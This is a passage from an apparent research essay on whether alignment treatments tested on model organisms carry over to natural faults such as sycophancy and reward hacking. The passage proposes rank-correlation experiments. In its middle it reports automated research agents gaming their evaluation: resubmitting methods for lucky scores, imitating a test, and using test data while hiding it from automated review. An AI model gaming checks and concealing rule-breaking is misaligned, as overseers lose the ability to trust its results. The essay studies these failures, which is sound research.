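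For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The best methods mostly reduced misbehaviour in simulated conversations of up to five turns and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that for deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

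The new tests and larger models make it less likely that the methods merely suited the original tests. But Chen and colleagues measured natural faults and did not try the methods on misalignment organisms, so we can't tell whether testing on organisms would have led to the same methods. The study also covers only faults that existing tests can measure.

The agents were another natural case. The team monitored 1,601 of their work sessions and found cheating in 2.4 per cent, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and some built training data to imitate a test. Others broke a rule, for example by using test data, and hid this so that their method would pass an automated review. Nobody had trained them to do this, and their instructions set out the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 was a released model, so it had already been through Anthropic's safety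 training. The true rate could be higher, because monitoring would miss an agent that hid its cheating well enough.

### Ranking treatments on organisms and on natural faults

These studies do not directly compare how the same treatments perform on model organisms and on natural faults. Researchers could rank several treatments by how well they correct a set of organisms, record the ranking, and then test whether it holds for unaltered models that already have the fault. This resembles Willner's comparison of drugs' potency in animals with their potency in patients, and Spearman's rank correlation would work here too.

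At least some of the treatments should be held out. Suppose, with invented results, that a team tests six kinds of fine-tuning and two methods that alter a model's internal activity while it runs. On the organisms, the six kinds of fine-tuning rank first to sixth, and the other two methods rank seventh and eighth. On natural faults, the other two methods rank first and second, and the six kinds of fine-tuning follow in the same order as before. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is 1 for the six kinds of fine-tuning, which looks like excellent validation, but −0.14 for all eight treatments, because results on the organisms greatly underestimate the methods that work differently.

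Matching rankings are also stronger evidence when more treatments are compared. If the rankings were random, four treatments would still fall into the same order one time in 24, and five would do so one time in 120. The sleeper-agent replication compared only two treatments, so the consistent order it found is weak evidence that rankings carry over from one organism to another.

Researchers already have much of what they would need. The organisms in the consistency-training study and the natural faults that Chen and colleagues treated both include sycophancy and reward hacking, and both teams have published their code. Training takes fairly little computing time at the scale Chen and colleagues used. Ten treatments on five versions of an organism, with three runs of each, would take about 75 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the tests.

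The team would need to include a placebo, such as training on pirate answers, and build the model organisms by different recipes. It should also treat natural faults in more than one model. Tagade and colleagues found that the ranking of treatments varied between models. If the ranking for natural faults varies in the same way, no organism could predict it for all of them. The agreement between two natural cases would show how well an organism could reasonably be expected to predict the ranking.

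The same experiment could test for circular validation. The team would form one group by keeping only the organisms that standard fine-tuning corrects, and leave a second group unselected. If the selected group predicted the fine-tuning results well but predicted the ranking of the held-out treatments less accurately than the unselected group did, the selection would have introduced the bias that critics describe in the antidepressant tests. If both groups predicted the ranking equally well, the selection would have done little harm, at least for faults like sycophancy that people can recognise in an unaltered model.
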